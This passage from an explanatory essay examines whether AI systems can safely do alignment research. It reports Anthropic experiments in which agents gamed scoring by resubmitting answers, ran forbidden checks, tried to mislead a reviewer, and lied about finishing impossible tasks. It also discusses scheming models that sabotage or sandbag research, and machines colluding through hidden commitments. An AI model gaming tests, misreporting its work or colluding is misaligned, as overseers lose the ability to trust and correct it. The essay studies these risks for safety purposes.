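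This escapes the circle if people can judge whether Agent 0 is trustworthy without relying on its advice. Leike thinks they can, because a human-level AI researcher would work in the same field as the people checking it, and they could read and understand what it was doing. But every later judgement depends partly on the ones before it, so the plan carries the same risk as Good's long series of docile machines.

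Yudkowsky doubts that any machine could be weak enough to be safe and still strong enough to help. In a list of objections on MIRI's website, he writes that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He also expects that many of the problems with superintelligence will not arise in weaker systems that people could study safely.

The sponge example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a harmless AI would be enough. It works less well against Carlsmith, who wants the first machine to do research rather than stop rivals. Still, developers have to finish the research and apply it before someone builds a dangerous machine without it. Carlsmith accepts this, and thinks people may fail simply because they don't allow enough time, staff or computing power.

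Carlsmith also argues that any AI capable of taking control from people would probably be capable of top-level alignment research, because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. He infers that someone would probably have an AI capable of this research for at least a while before people lost control. That may be right, but the AI might already be powerful enough to be dangerous during that time. If the first model that could do the research could also take control, people would have no safe adviser to ask.

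For that reason Carlsmith does not rely on weakness alone. He hopes that scheming will not arise in the systems people want to use, or that people will detect and prevent it. A third possibility, which he calls "quite scary", is to get good research out of a machine that is scheming anyway. Such a machine might sabotage its work, or deliberately do mediocre work and withhold its best ideas.

### Two experiments at Anthropic

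Anthropic has tested how well current models can do alignment research. Its first experiment used a problem that Burns, Leike, Sutskever and colleagues had studied in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People may one day have to supervise machines more intelligent than themselves, so the researchers looked at a similar case in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

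PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's score, *S* is the strong model's score after learning from the weak one, and *C* is the strong model's score after learning from correct answers. If *W* is 60%, *S* is 70% and *C* is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four existing methods. The agents devised their own methods, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. They reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000.

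The figure of 0.97 probably overstates the agents' success, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and choose the best. Their top method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, which is better evidence that they had found something real. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance.

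The agents also cheated. One trick was to change a single answer and resubmit the set to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. On the coding problems, the agents were supposed to learn from the weak model's judgement, but some ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

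*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader experiment. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Teams of five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, checked the model's scores on several public tests and tried again.

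The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The share was smallest for sycophancy and largest for exploiting flawed measures of success. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The participants' 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the participants could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' results is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not affect how well they did.

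In the part of the experiment closest to the step-by-step plan, Claude Sonnet 5 worked to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the measured safety gap using about 2,400 training examples. After full alignment training, Anthropic's released version closed 72%.

Here one machine helped align a stronger one, as the proviso would require if "it" includes the first machine's successors. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to improve that version's score on the same automated audit that produced these figures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

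Of the 1,601 methods that agents proposed in the main experiments, 39 involved cheating that a monitor caught. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance, and in 8 it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best. They warn that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

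### Is advice easier to check than to invent?

Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour. If advice on control is also easier to check than to produce, people could use a machine's ideas without being able to come up with them. This was roughly the experience of Wen and colleagues, who took far less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than they would have taken to invent them.

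The online post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample from computer science. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. People who can choose what to accept can avoid this problem by asking for a program simple enough to check and rejecting the rest. But they would also have to reject a correct method of control that was too complicated to follow, and an ultraintelligent machine might have no simpler one to offer.

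Yudkowsky compares a control method supplied by the machine to an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could have studied the design without understanding why the air came out cold, because they did not know the physics. But they could have built one and felt the air. A method for controlling an ultraintelligent machine is much harder to test, because people may not survive a failure.

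Carlsmith thinks some kinds of research are harder to judge than others. The easiest is research that aims to improve a single number, like the scores in Anthropic's experiments. Ordinary science is harder, but people can use experiments and mathematics to check it. They mostly have to judge conceptual research, such as philosophy, by thinking it over, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest, including tests for scheming and tools for seeing what goes on inside a model.

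People can also judge the model doing the research instead of the research itself. If the model does good work wherever they can check it, and they understand how its training carries over to new tasks, they may have reason to trust it on questions they cannot check. Patients trust doctors on much the same basis. That trust would be misplaced if the model were like Bostrom's deceptive oracle, which answers correctly only when it predicts that people can verify the answer.

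Bowkis and colleagues argue that disastrous errors could go unnoticed even if no machine is scheming. Training rewards research that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Machines may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test's purpose to the model it is testing.

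Even if every experiment is sound, someone has to decide what the results imply about a machine that nobody has yet deployed. Scientists have often misjudged what their evidence implied. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Their mistake could safely go uncorrected for decades, but people who wrongly concluded that an ultraintelligent machine was safe might deploy it before they found the mistake.

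Current models already give false reports about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but people who ask a machine for a way to control its successors will not know whether there is one.

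### Comparing several answers

Bostrom's idea of comparing the answers of several isolated oracles assumes that they could not coordinate. Yudkowsky replies that sufficiently intelligent machines could cooperate without communicating, by reasoning about one another's code. He imagines a machine whose hidden goal is to make staples submitting a design to a checker whose hidden goal is to make paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approved the design. He adds that machines of human-level intelligence could not verify such a commitment, so the argument is not an objection to comparing the answers of early automated researchers.

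Early researchers may agree simply because they think alike. Copies of a model are identical, and different models often learn from similar data. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents that chose their own directions soon settled on a few, and made slower progress than agents that were assigned different ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy were versions of one published technique.

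Agreement between such researchers can be very misleading. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but may all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the model is safe, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers will be reassuring whatever the model is like. The chance of scheming is then

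(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

People could reduce the overlap by using models from different developers or asking some teams to start from a different theory, but they would have to know what the researchers had in common, and some of that may be hidden. A new ability in the next model could also undermine many papers at once. Methods that use AI to help people check AI, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, do not yet handle this problem well. To measure how much reviewers miss, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.
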